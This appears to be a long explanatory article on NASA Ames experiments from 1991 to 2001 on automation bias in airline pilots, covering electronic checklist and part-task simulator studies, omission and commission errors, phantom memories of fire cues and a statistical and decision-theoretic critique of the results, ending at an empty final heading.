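# NASA Ames simulator experiments on automation bias in airline pilots

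## Cockpit automation and the errors the experiments were built to study

Automation bias is the use of automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. From the early 1990s to 2001, a small group of researchers working with NASA's Ames Research Center in California looked for it in airline pilots and in students doing a much simplified version of a pilot's job. Airliners of the period carried computers that navigated, held altitude and displayed a message when an engine was failing. The computers were right nearly all the time. The researchers wanted to know how people behave when a message is false or fails to appear when it should.

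### What a glass-cockpit crew has to watch

Early pilots flew mostly by looking outside. Kathleen Mosier (2009) recounts in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that airmail pilots often followed railroad tracks, and that their planes had one landing light angled downward to make the tracks easier to see at night. Instruments gradually replaced eyesight so that aircraft could fly in cloud and darkness. Then, in the generation of aircraft that included the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, computer-driven screens replaced many of the instruments. Pilots call a flight deck that presents its information mainly on such screens a glass cockpit. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* reports that half a dozen cathode ray tubes replaced hundreds of gauges and instruments.

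The flight management system (FMS) is the onboard computer that stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. Pilots type in the route on a keypad with a small screen, and a moving map shows the aircraft's progress. If someone has typed a wrong waypoint, the map will show the aircraft on course even though the route is wrong. So the crew has to compare the map with the air traffic control clearance, the chart, and bearings and distances from ground radio beacons.

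The autopilot steers the aircraft, following either the FMS or values that a pilot dials into the mode control panel, a strip of controls at the top centre of the instrument panel. To check it, a pilot compares the altimeter, airspeed, heading and vertical speed with the selected mode. Crews sometimes get this wrong. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into mountains near Strasbourg. Mosier relates that the pilots apparently wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had the autopilot in a mode where the setting "–33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. That is nearly four times the descent rate of a 3.3-degree path at 145 knots, a typical approach speed, which is about 850 feet per minute.

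Many Boeing aircraft display warnings on the engine indicating and crew alerting system (EICAS), which also shows engine readings. An EICAS message is a conclusion that a program has drawn from sensor data. The engine's temperature and thrust readings are more direct evidence, and a real engine fire will usually produce more than one indication. Smoke and noise are also evidence. Mosier notes that such low-tech cues can be critical for diagnosing problems in a high-tech system.

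Even "raw" readings are only relatively raw, because designers process much of the data before it reaches a screen. They also hide some of it behind simple-looking displays, so the pilot may have to look for the reading that contradicts a message. In bad weather there may be nothing outside the window to check against. Mosier says the pilot needs "coherence", meaning that engine readings, flight mode and position should all fit together, and one item that doesn't fit is a sign of trouble. The NASA experimenters planted such items and recorded how people responded.

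### Omission, commission and complacency

An omission error is a failure to respond to an event because the automation did not flag it. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA Ames memorandum on how to design cockpits around their crews, describes two fatal accidents that appear to involve such errors, a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas. Both crews were required to check the aircraft's configuration before takeoff. Apparently neither did, and in both aircraft the automatic warning meant to catch that lapse did not work. Billings writes that reliance on a usually dependable device may have affected the crews' behavior, but does not claim that they took the silence as confirmation.

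A commission error is following a wrong automated directive, either without checking other information or despite contrary information. For example, a message might flash that the number 1 engine is on fire and recommend shutting it down, while the gauges show number 1 running normally and number 2 failing. A pilot of a twin-engined aircraft who obeys the message shuts down the good engine. Skitka gives this example in *Automation*, the final report to NASA on five of the group's studies. The group gave it to students as a written problem.

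That definition covers both a pilot who never looks at the gauges and one who sees that they conflict with the computer but follows the computer anyway. Both shut down the same engine, so a simulator log of switch positions cannot distinguish between them, but a display that makes the gauges easier to notice would help only the pilot who never looked.

Working equipment can also issue a wrong directive. In November 2010 an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 burst shortly after takeoff from Singapore, and debris damaged many other systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) describe in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* how the alerting system kept directing the crew to the same actions, even as a fuel leak pushed the aircraft further out of balance. The alerting logic could not take the whole situation into account. The pilots eventually put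 the list of actions aside, worked out what was still functioning, and landed safely.

The researchers' use of the term "automation bias" changed slightly over the years. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, applied it to the omission and commission errors that result when people use automated cues in place of vigilant information seeking. By 2009 Mosier was calling it a flawed decision process. Researchers can count errors but have to infer the process behind them. People miss gauge readings for many reasons, including overload, and some of those misses would happen without automation. To attribute an omission to automation bias, a researcher needs some idea of how often people miss the same event without the aid.

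Complacency is a neighbouring idea, and the two are easy to run together. It means monitoring an automated system less than the situation requires, so that its failures are missed; Raja Parasuraman and colleagues ran a separate line of experiments on it. Take a pilot who glances at the altimeter less and less because the autopilot has always levelled off on time. If the autopilot one day flies through the assigned altitude and the pilot doesn't notice, that is complacency, and it is an omission error as well. Commission errors are where the ideas come apart. A pilot who shuts down an engine within seconds of a false fire message has been quite alert, and has responded promptly to the wrong thing. What went missing was the check between the message and the action. (Skitka's report also uses "complacency" more loosely, for a general slackness that people might show with or without automation.)

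### The researchers and what worried them

Mosier worked at NASA Ames through the San Jose State University Foundation and later moved to San Francisco State University. Linda Skitka, a psychologist, ran the other half of the collaboration from the University of Illinois at Chicago, under a cooperative research agreement with Ames (NCC 2-986). Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani, both at Ames, worked with Mosier on the earliest simulator studies. Susan Heers and Mark Burdick joined as co-authors in the middle of the decade. Burdick was at Ames by the time Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported on the work. Broadly, pilots flew simulators at Ames, while Skitka's group tested students, who took part for course credit and used software that Ames had written.

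Highly automated airliners with two-person crews had been in service for ten years when Billings wrote, and US accident rates had held level or fallen over that time, so the research was not a response to a wave of crashes. Some automation had clearly saved lives. Accidents in which a crew flew a sound aircraft into the ground dropped sharply after ground proximity warning systems were introduced in 1975.

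But Billings also saw a trend in the other direction, with some accidents and a larger number of incidents that seemed to come from the way crews and automation worked together. Incident reports suggested one way this happened. Manufacturers had installed altitude alerts and configuration warnings as a backup for when a pilot missed a step, but after years of dependable service crews were treating them as the main safeguard. The airlines had noticed too, and their trade body, the Air Transport Association, put automation at the top of its national plan for human factors and complained that nobody had a scientific basis for dividing tasks between pilot and machine.

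Checklists were a more specific worry because the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, had cited their improper use in several crashes. Electronic checklists could help by keeping track of skipped items, but Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) warned in *Electronic Checklists* that they might also create new problems. A crew that relies on the screen to remember the items may also rely on it to judge whether they make sense.

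In 1994 the Safety Board reviewed 37 accidents that it attributed to airline crews and found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84 percent of them, according to *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*. That figure does not bear directly on automation. It combines pilots who failed to watch the instruments with pilots who failed to speak up to a colleague, and it does not show how often crews monitor just as badly and land without incident. Accident files in general contain the flights on which reliance on automation went wrong and almost none of the flights on which it did no harm. They also cannot show what the same crew would have done with a different display, so the researchers needed a simulator to study that.

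### Three test settings

The Advanced Concepts Flight Simulator (ACFS) at Ames was the most realistic setting. It allowed full-mission simulation, in which a full crew flies a complete flight with normal procedures and air traffic control. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, had airline crews fly an ordinary four-leg short-haul trip in it. In such a setting, a false message reaches pilots while they are busy with other work, much as it would on an airline flight. But full-mission simulation gives experimenters less control. Flights take hours and crews are hard to recruit, so samples stay small and each crew can face a given emergency perhaps once. Crews also make their own choices, and after one has turned back and another has continued, the experimenter is no longer comparing them under the same conditions.

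The mini-ACFS was a smaller version for part-task simulation, which reproduces only the displays and duties under study. Researchers could still test professional glass-cockpit pilots with their usual habits, and could give every pilot the same planned events in a shorter session. The simulation left out much of the surrounding flight, and the single-pilot experiments also left out the second pilot, who on a real flight deck might question a decision.

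W/PANES, NASA's Workload/Performance Simulation software, ran on an ordinary 486 desktop computer with a 14-inch monitor. Skitka describes a screen in four parts. In the upper right, the participant used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a constantly drifting circle, which took most of their attention. In the lower right, a pink square moved slowly across a map past red and blue triangles, and the participant pressed a matching button for each triangle, as a stand-in for a radio call. The lower left contained gauges. When one entered its red zone, the participant pressed that gauge's button, and when the gauges went red together, the participant pressed a reset button. A missed gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

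The automated monitoring aid (AMA), in the upper left, was an imperfect computer prompt that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka's group built it to fail at planned points. In the version with 100 events, it stayed silent on six and gave a wrong directive on six more. The researchers told participants that the aid could err but the gauges and map were always accurate, so every event had a known right answer. This leaves hardly any room for argument about commission errors, whereas in the ACFS it is possible to debate what a reasonable pilot would have done.

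W/PANES also let researchers give a second group the identical task without the aid. That is very hard to do with glass-cockpit pilots, because an airliner without its automation is a different aircraft. But the students had no flying careers behind them and nothing at stake beyond course credit, and no airline would accept an aid that erred on 12 events in 100. The desktop task cannot show whether someone who relies on such an unreliable aid has a stronger habit than a pilot who relies on equipment that has worked for years, or simply cares less.

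### The studies from 1991 to 2001

The first study, by Degani and Palmer in 1991, tested a paper checklist and two electronic ones that differed in how much the crew had to do, using twelve crews from one major airline in the ACFS. A 1992 paper by Mosier and colleagues examined what the checklists implied for the crew's decision about a simulated engine shutdown. The group continued to study that problem, and Skitka later gave students a written engine scenario modelled on it.

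The terms "omission error" and "commission error" came into use when Skitka became involved. Her report traces them to several of the group's papers, the earliest by Mosier, Skitka and Korte in 1994. In *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (October 1994), Heers, Marchioro and colleagues moved to a simple flight task and added accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's performance to someone else. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported a series of studies on two populations. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues published the main experiment with professional pilots, in which glass-cockpit pilots flew part-task scenarios.

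Skitka's five studies date from the later 1990s, and all of them used students. In one, 80 students did the W/PANES task, some with the monitoring aid and some without. In another, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*, 144 students did the task either alone or in pairs. The other three studies were done on paper, and students chose between a computer and a set of gauges. Seventy students did the aircraft problem, 69 did one about a car and about 60 did one about a nuclear power plant.

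Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell published the last study in the series in 2001. They tested professional pilots in crews of two in the mini-ACFS, with no matching group of pilots flying alone. The student experiment, run in tandem, compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone.

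## Full-mission simulation: engine shutdowns with paper and electronic checklists

Degani and Palmer hoped to reduce four kinds of checklist lapse, which Myers (2016) lists in *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*. A pilot may lose track of the current item and pass over it, miss an item after an interruption, put one off on purpose and forget to go back to it, or announce that an item is done when it isn't. Myers cites a Federal Aviation Administration analysis that found 279 accidents involving checklist errors between 1983 and 1993, with 215 deaths. A paper card does little to prevent these lapses because it looks the same whether or not the reader has skipped a line.

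### The three checklists

The experiment compared a paper checklist, which served as the control, with two electronic checklists installed in the ACFS. The version Degani and Palmer called "manual-sensed" required the crew to acknowledge each completed item by hand. The "automatic-sensed" version marked completed items on the display without requiring acknowledgement.

With a paper checklist, one pilot reads an item such as the landing gear aloud, and the other is supposed to look at the gear lever and its lights before answering. The manual-sensed version still requires a pilot to acknowledge each item, which is an occasion to look, although a pilot in a hurry can acknowledge an item without looking. With the automatic-sensed version, the gear item may already be marked complete when the list appears. The pilot can still check the lights, but the procedure doesn't require it.

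Automatic sensing is meant to add a second, independent check. Suppose a pilot misses a wrongly set item one time in 100 and the sensor misses it one time in 1,000. If the two checks are independent, both miss it one time in 100,000. If the pilot reads the display instead of checking the item, the failure rate is the sensor's own, one in 1,000. That is still better than the pilot alone, but 100 times the rate the designer expected. Degani and Palmer reported evidence of such a downside in a checklist meant to be "fully redundant" with the crew's own monitoring. Myers draws a similar warning from their work, that pilots who depend too much on the electronic list can lose awareness of what the aircraft is doing.

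For routine items, the concern was omission errors. The engine shutdown raised the possibility of a commission error, because in that situation the electronic checklist could lead a crew to do something harmful.

### Two damaged engines

In the emergency, each crew had two damaged engines and conflicting evidence about which was worse. According to the group's 1998 paper on professional pilots, the crew received contradictory fire indications during takeoff. The automatic-sensed checklist recommended shutting down engine 1, which was supposedly on fire, but the ordinary engine readings showed that engine 1 was recovering and that engine 2 had suffered more damage. Skitka also describes the automated devices and traditional indicators as pointing to different engines.

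The correct action was to leave engine 1 running. A crew that shut it down would depend on the worse engine during a phase of flight that requires a lot of thrust. The evidence against the checklist was on the instrument panel, but to use it the crew had to delay the shutdown long enough to compare the readings for both engines.

According to the 1998 paper, 75 percent of crews with the automatic-sensed checklist shut down engine 1, the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of crews with the paper checklist. Later reviews repeat these figures, often describing them as the share of crews who followed wrong advice from an electronic or a paper checklist. That wording is a little imprecise, because a paper checklist lists the steps for shutting down an engine but cannot sense which engine is in trouble, so the crews with paper received no equivalent advice.

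They also leave out the crews with the manual-sensed checklist, the most interesting group for a designer. If those crews behaved like the paper crews, having to acknowledge each item may be enough to keep pilots looking at their instruments. If they behaved like the automatic-sensed crews, the problem would seem to be having the checklist on a screen that shows the aircraft's state at all. Comparing only the paper and automatic-sensed crews cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

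The scoring is also open to some dispute. A fire indication during takeoff is a strong reason to act, and a crew that believed engine 1 was on fire might reasonably have feared the fire more than the damage to engine 2. A crew might also have kept both engines running at reduced thrust and returned to land. The experimenters knew the true condition of the engines, but the crew had to work it out just after takeoff. The shutdown can fairly be called an error based on its outcome, but that does not establish that every crew that made it was careless.

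The 1998 paper reports that, on the cockpit audiotapes, crews with the automated checklist tended to discuss much less information before shutting the engine down. That fits automation bias, but pilots can look at a gauge without mentioning it. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, returned to the Degani and Palmer study to examine nonverbal communication. Segal argued that pilots learn a great deal from watching each other act, and found that differences in cockpit design changed both how pilots dealt with the aircraft and how they cooperated. The quieter crews may therefore have searched for less information, or may have exchanged the same information without speaking.

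Segal's argument also suggests that automatic sensing has a drawback unrelated to trust in the computer. When a pilot reaches for a control or touches a checklist item, the other pilot can see which step the first is on and may object. When the computer completes an item on its own, the other pilot loses that signal.

### Shutting down an engine from memory

In the 1992 paper, Mosier, Palmer and Degani also compared performing the procedure from memory with performing it from the checklist. Airlines have pilots memorize the first steps of some emergency procedures because a crew with a fire may not have time to find the right page. But pilots can begin a well-learned drill before anyone has decided whether it is the right one.

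A pilot's report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Segal reproduces, gives a good picture of this. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when a horn warned that the air pressure in the cabin had fallen to the level found above 10,000 feet. Before the captain could silence the horn and analyse the problem, the first officer had started an emergency descent, with the throttles at idle, the speed brakes out and the transponder set to the emergency code. The captain called it "exactly by the book" and complained that there had been no discussion. By the time the captain understood that a descent was in progress, the aircraft was well below its cruising altitude. The first officer may have been quite right to descend. The report is about the order of events, in which the action came first and the diagnosis was left to catch up. (Pilots submit these reports voluntarily, so they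 cannot show how often this happens.)

Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded that memory drills and the more automatic kind of checklist both make the procedure more automatic, which they believed would discourage crews from gathering information and might lead to dangerous errors. The particular danger with the checklist is that pilots will rely on the system state it shows and stop consulting the system itself.

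Memory drills complicate the use of the study as evidence for automation bias, because a pilot who shuts down an engine from memory is not following a computer's advice. If the drills cut short the search for information in the same way, part of what happened with the electronic checklist may come from having a ready-made response, whatever its source. The computer could still make the problem worse by naming a particular engine. Measuring how much worse would require varying the advice and the drill separately, with enough crews in every combination. Twelve crews spread evenly over three checklists and two ways of performing the procedure would leave only two crews per combination.

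### Three crews against one

Dividing twelve crews equally among three checklists gives four crews per checklist. The reported shares of 75 and 25 percent therefore almost certainly mean that three of the four crews using the automatic-sensed checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with one of the four using paper, a difference of two crews.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing proportions in very small samples, shows how little that can bear. Take the eight crews in these two groups, four of whom shut down engine 1. Suppose that the checklist made no difference, so that the same four crews would have made the same mistake with either one. There are 70 ways to divide eight crews into two groups of four. In 16 of them, exactly three of the four mistaken crews land in the automatic-sensed group, and in one of them all four do. Another 17 divisions are just as lopsided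 in the other direction. The two-sided probability of a gap at least this large is therefore

p = (16 + 1 + 16 + 1) / 70 = 34 / 70 ≈ 0.49

Chance alone would produce such a gap about half the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that probability is below 0.05.

Counting pilots instead of crews would make the result look stronger without adding evidence. Comparing six of eight pilots with two of eight gives p of about 0.13, but the two pilots in a crew share a cockpit and shut down one engine between them, so they are not independent cases. If "electronic checklist" covers both electronic groups, the difference is still not statistically significant. Even if six of those eight crews had made the error, compared with one of four using paper, p would be about 0.22.

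The study was also too small to detect even a large effect reliably. With four crews in each group, a difference between two groups is significant at the 0.05 level only if all four crews in one group make the error and none in the other do. If the true error rates were 75 and 25 percent, a complete split in that direction would occur about one time in ten. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large would require nearly twenty crews per checklist, or close to sixty for all three.

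The p-value of 0.49 is not evidence that the checklists were equally safe. The observed split is almost three times as likely if the true error rates are 75 and 25 percent as if both are 50 percent. This weakly supports the researchers' interpretation, and the comparison is generous to them because it sets their best-fitting hypothesis against a single alternative. The individual rates are just as uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 19 to 99 percent for three errors in four, and about 1 to 81 percent for one error in four.

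### What airline crews in a full simulator add

The study provides stronger evidence for a simpler point, that trained airline crews flying together under normal procedures can shut down the better of two engines while the readings that would have corrected them are in view. Four of the eight crews in the two groups did so. The 95 percent confidence interval for that combined rate starts at about 16 percent, so the error was not a rare one for this emergency. Because the experimenters designed the conflict, the result does not show how often real emergencies are this confusing.

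The simulation's realism makes several obvious explanations for the error much less plausible than they would be in a desktop task. The participants were working airline pilots with a colleague beside them, and the emergency occurred during an otherwise routine short-haul trip. However, all the crews came from one airline, so any peculiarity in how it taught engine failures or checklist use would affect all three groups.

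Billings had suggested that crews come to rely on a warning device after years of dependable service. No crew in this experiment had years of experience with these checklists, which NASA had designed for research, so if the automatic-sensed version did change what crews did, it did so soon after they first used it. Pilots may have extended their general trust in cockpit computers to the new checklists. Or the unfamiliar display may have taken up attention they would otherwise have given to the engines, in which case the effect might fade with practice.

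These findings don't settle whether airlines should prefer paper checklists. Myers reports that an unpublished Boeing simulator study found 46 percent fewer errors with an electronic checklist than with a paper one. Boeing introduced an electronic checklist on the 777 in the 1990s. It makes pilots work through the steps in order and uses sensors to keep some steps open until the pilot has completed them. This guards well against skipped items, which were Degani and Palmer's original concern, but less well against shutting down the wrong engine, because a sensor can confirm that a pilot has shut down engine 1 but not that engine 1 was the correct choice.

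## Part-task simulation: airline pilots flying alone

Four crews per checklist were too few to settle much. For their main study of airline pilots, published in 1998, Mosier and colleagues gave up most of the full simulator's realism for more cases and tighter control. They tested 25 professional glass-cockpit pilots, one at a time, in the mini-ACFS, and planted the same faults in each pilot's flight. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the flights as running from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of the Boeing 747-400.

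On an airline flight, one pilot normally handles the aircraft while the other monitors, and both confirm a new altitude when a controller assigns it. In the mini-ACFS, each pilot did both jobs without a first officer, so the error rates below are not estimates of how often airline crews make these mistakes. The experiment also varied accountability, but this made no significant difference to performance, so the results here combine all the pilots.

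### Three silent faults and one false alarm

In three of the planted events, pilots could make an omission error because the automation mishandled a routine instruction and no alert signaled the mistake.

In the altitude fault, the aircraft was cleared to a new altitude, but the automation loaded it incorrectly. Pilots could catch the error immediately by comparing the selected altitude with the clearance, or later, when the altimeter showed the aircraft heading for the wrong level.

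With the heading fault, the pilot commanded a turn and the flight system did not carry it out properly. Rechecking the setting would not have helped much, because the command was correct. The pilot had to read the aircraft's actual heading to notice the fault.

In the last silent fault, the automation loaded the wrong radio frequency. The pilot could detect this by comparing the frequency on the radio display with the one the controller had assigned. Unlike a wrong altitude, a wrong frequency doesn't affect the aircraft's flight path, so the pilot may not notice it until nobody answers a call.

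The engine fire tested for a commission error. An EICAS message reported a fire that did not exist, and none of the pilot's other sources of information supported the message.

| Planted event | Where a pilot could catch it | Pilots who erred |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude clearance loaded wrongly | Selected altitude, then the altimeter | 44% |
| Heading change not carried out | The aircraft's actual heading | 48% |
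| Radio frequency loaded wrongly | Frequency shown on the radio display | 71% |
| False engine fire message | The other fire indicators, all normal | All who met it |

### What the pilots missed

Pilots missed about 55 percent of the three silent faults overall. In a sample of 25, the percentages in the first two rows of the table correspond to 11 and 12 pilots. No whole number out of 25 gives 71 percent, so at least one pilot probably had no usable trial of that event; 17 out of 24 would fit.

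These rates are high for airline pilots, even allowing for the small sample. The 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate on the altitude fault runs from about 24 to 65 percent, so even at the low end, roughly one in four pilots working alone in this simulator would miss a wrong altitude.

The pilots caught the more serious faults more often. A wrong altitude or heading can bring an aircraft into conflict with other traffic or high ground, while a wrong frequency is usually a nuisance that the crew can quickly fix. The busy pilots seem to have rationed their attention, giving more of it to faults that could do the most harm. If they had simply left everything to the computer, the consequences of a fault should not have affected how often they caught it. The 2001 crew study also found that an event's importance was among the best predictors of how pilots performed.

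The evidence that importance affected detection in the solo study is weaker than the table suggests. If the altitude and frequency figures came from separate groups of pilots, a simple test of the difference would give a p-value of about 0.06. They came from the same pilots, so a proper test would require data on which pilots missed which events. Pilots may also have caught the important faults more often because those faults were easier to see. A wrong altitude or heading keeps showing up on displays that pilots scan constantly for as long as the aircraft flies it, while a wrong frequency sits in a small window that pilots have no reason to look at again. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment with an important fault in an obscure place and a trivial one in a prominent place.

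Some researchers would question whether these misses were errors of judgment. In their 2017 NASA report, Mosier and colleagues discuss an argument by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh that people should monitor a system only as often as its reliability warrants. By that reasoning, a pilot whose automation has loaded thousands of altitudes correctly has good reason not to check the next one closely. Mosier and colleagues call the idea reasonable but reply that applying it to automation as reliable as an airliner's would lead to almost no monitoring.

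Both sides also need to consider the harm a miss could do. If the automation misloads one altitude in 10,000, whether a two-second check is worthwhile depends on that rate multiplied by the harm an unnoticed wrong altitude would do. If the harm is a mid-air collision, even a tiny probability can justify the check. The check might well not be worthwhile for a radio frequency, in which case many of the frequency misses were not foolish. The altitude misses are much harder to excuse this way.

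A bigger gap in the omission result is that no pilots flew the same route without the automation, so the experiment cannot separate how much of the 55 percent was due to automation bias and how much to one person doing two people's work. Skitka's comparison group without automation was made up of students, but the 2017 report cites experiments in which pilots detected engine malfunctions less often with automated support than when they did the task manually. Automation therefore likely contributed to the misses in the mini-ACFS.

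### The engine fire

According to Aviation Today, the experimenters reminded the pilots during preparation for the flights that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. The pilots therefore knew what else to check, so ignorance of the other indicators does not explain how they responded.

The EICAS message then appeared in flight, but none of the other indicators supported it. Every pilot who encountered the event shut down the engine, which was working normally.

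Aviation Today reports that "virtually all" of the pilots shut the engine down. Mosier and colleagues report that all of them did, and theirs is the better authority because Mosier ran the study. Either result is unusually lopsided for an experiment on human judgment. Even if only 20 of the 25 pilots met the event and all 20 shut the engine down, the true rate among similar pilots in the same situation would almost certainly be above 80 percent.

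On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs of one it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had shut down a good engine despite knowing this and having recently heard the list of things to check.

This is odd given how pilots describe handling equipment trouble elsewhere. Jacobson and Mosier studied pilots' incident reports in 2004, and Mosier summarizes their findings. In traffic conflicts in good visibility, pilots tended to describe reacting quickly to a familiar pattern. For equipment problems, they more often described checking and cross-checking indicators before settling on a diagnosis. An engine fire is an equipment problem, so the mini-ACFS pilots should have been cross-checking.

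Two explanations seem plausible. Fire may be an exception, because pilots learn to treat it as urgent and practise a drill for it. Alternatively, the incident reports may make pilots' decisions look more orderly than they were. A pilot writing up an event at home knows which indicators turned out to matter and can easily add checks that didn't happen. The false memories in the mini-ACFS study make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

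### Phantom memory

When the pilots explained why they had shut the engine down, about 67 percent recalled at least one indication of fire that the simulator had never displayed. Given the sample size, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 43 to 85 percent. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues called these false recollections phantom memory, and found that pilots were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see.

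Phantom memory suggests that the commission errors were mostly not deliberate decisions to trust the computer over the instruments. Two-thirds of these pilots remembered the rest of the panel as consistent with the message. Pilots who had knowingly discounted the gauges would presumably have said afterwards that the gauges looked normal but that they trusted the warning.

The false memory also makes the contradiction between what the pilots did and what they said on the questionnaire less stark. A pilot who sincerely remembers a second sign of fire can believe that one message is never enough and still see nothing wrong with the shutdown. The remaining third had no such memory to explain why they broke their own rule.

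How the memories arose is less clear, and there are at least three accounts.

One explanation is misperception. A pilot who has just read that an engine is on fire glances at the engine display expecting trouble and mistakes a normal reading for an abnormal one. The pilot later remembers that misreading accurately. Mosier leans toward this explanation, describing a "false coherence" in which pilots see what they expect instead of what is on the panel. Later work shows that people can look at information without taking it in. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues in 2008, which the 2017 report summarizes, people who avoided a commission error spent longer looking at the information that could expose the false advice. Some of those who made the error had looked at it too, apparently without absorbing it. Manzey called this "looking-but-not-seeing". Sarter and colleagues found in 2007 that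 pilots often looked directly at the autopilot mode display and still didn't register that the mode had changed.

The pilots may also have perceived nothing wrong at the time and filled in the rest later, when they recalled the event. People usually remember the gist of a scene rather than each reading, and when asked for details they supply the ones that usually go with it. A pilot who remembers "engine fire" may therefore remember a high temperature as well. The briefing could have made this more likely, because it had recently reminded the pilots of five signs of fire, and people easily confuse hearing about a sign with seeing it.

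The third account is self-justification. For a professional pilot who has just shut down an engine, "I saw the message and reacted" is an embarrassing answer to give a researcher who asks why. Under that kind of pressure, a pilot's memory can shift toward a more defensible explanation without any intent to lie. The false cues came up while pilots were explaining their decisions, when the need to justify oneself is greatest, which fits this account.

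In the crew study, two crews left the engine running and correctly reported that no other indicators were present, so the absence of the cues was noticeable to somebody who looked. All three accounts predict this result, so it does not help choose between them. Crews who perceived the panel correctly would have had no reason to shut the engine down, crews who concluded there was no fire would have had no reason to fill in other signs of one, and crews who left the engine running had no drastic action to justify.

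Better tests could help distinguish misperception, reconstruction and self-justification. An experimenter could freeze the simulator seconds after the shutdown, blank the screens and ask for the engine temperature. A false reading then would make misperception more likely, while false readings that appeared only an hour later would make reconstruction more likely. An eye tracker would show whether the pilots had looked at the relevant gauge. To test for self-justification, a second group of pilots, with no decision of their own to defend, could watch a recording of the flight and report what they saw.

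The answer matters for cockpit design. If pilots look at a normal gauge and see an abnormal reading, requiring them to look won't help much, and designers would do better to make normal readings harder to mistake. If pilots never look and later falsely remember an abnormal reading, requiring a check before shutdown might prevent the error. Under any of the three accounts, accident investigators have reason to be cautious. A surviving pilot may sincerely but wrongly report a high engine temperature, so the flight data recorder is more reliable evidence.

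### Was it reasonable to shut the engine down?

A pilot might fairly object to calling the shutdown an error. An engine fire can destroy an aircraft, while airliners are built to fly with one engine out. If missing a real fire is so much worse than shutting down a working engine, a pilot should shut down on fairly weak evidence and accept an occasional false alarm.

The objection can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability that the fire is real, F the harm from leaving a real fire alone, and S the harm from shutting down a good engine. Shutting down is better than ignoring the message if

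p × F > (1 − p) × S, which is the same as p > S / (F + S)

If an unattended fire is 100 times as bad as a needless shutdown, a pilot should shut down the engine whenever the probability of fire is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. The pilot should therefore act on a fire message even if nine in ten such messages are false.

Mosier and colleagues describe a real flight on which delay did harm. American Airlines flight 1400, an MD-82, was climbing out of St. Louis in September 2007 when a starter valve stuck open and set an engine on fire. The crew interrupted the fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were turning back. Hydraulic and electrical failures followed, which the National Transportation Safety Board attributed partly to the crew's delay in completing critical items, including shutting off fuel to the burning engine.

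But the formula compares shutting down with ignoring the message, and nobody was asking the pilots to ignore it. The alternative was to spend a few seconds looking at the other indicators. Let D be the extra harm a real fire does in those seconds. If the check gives the right answer, then looking first is better than shutting down at once whenever

p × D < (1 − p) × S

If nine in ten fire messages are genuine, checking the instruments first is the better policy as long as a needless shutdown is more than nine times as bad as the delay in responding to a real fire. That seems likely when the check is a few seconds' glance at instruments in front of the pilot, but less likely when it takes several minutes of troubleshooting. The delay on flight 1400 was of the longer kind, but it happened because the crew was slow to work through a checklist for a real fire, not because they were comparing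 engine readings.

The objection has a better version, which grants the check and asks what a pilot should conclude from it. Five normal indicators do not prove that there is no fire. Keep the assumption that nine messages in ten are genuine, and suppose that one genuine fire in 20 leaves all five other indicators normal, while a false message always does. After the check, the odds of a real fire are

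9 × 1/20 = 0.45 to 1, or a probability of about 31 percent

That is far above the 1 percent threshold, so on these assumptions a careful pilot would look at the panel, find nothing wrong and still shut the engine down. If only one genuine fire in 1,000 leaves the other indicators normal, the probability drops to about 0.9 percent and the two choices are nearly equally good. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often a real engine fire triggers one message while the other indicators stay normal, which depends more on engines and sensors than on psychology.

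The value of F is also open to question. A pilot who leaves the engine running after a check can pull it back to idle and keep watching, and a real fire will probably give further signs before long. The relevant harm is then the harm of a late response, which is much smaller than the harm of no response. If a late response is about as bad as a needless shutdown, the threshold rises from 1 percent to 50 percent, and the pilot facing a 31 percent chance of fire should leave the engine running.

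Made-up numbers can't settle whether shutting down the engine was a mistake, but the pilots said on the questionnaire that without additional signs of fire, leaving it running would be safer. As professionals, they had some knowledge of how engine fires behave. Their answer implies that they considered the probability of a fire with no other symptoms too low to justify a shutdown, so they made a mistake by their own standard.

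This reply is strong but not conclusive. Pilots answering at leisure, after an experiment that was evidently about fire warnings, may endorse a stricter rule than they would apply in the air. Most pilots never have an engine fire in service. They practise for one in simulators, where an instructor who triggers a fire warning nearly always wants to see the fire drill, so a pilot in the mini-ACFS could reasonably have taken the message as a cue to perform it. Shutting down the engine also put no passengers at risk. These conditions would explain the unanimity without implying that pilots would be equally hasty in a real aircraft. They would not easily explain the phantom memories, because a pilot who knew that this was a drill could have said so.

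### One event and no comparison group

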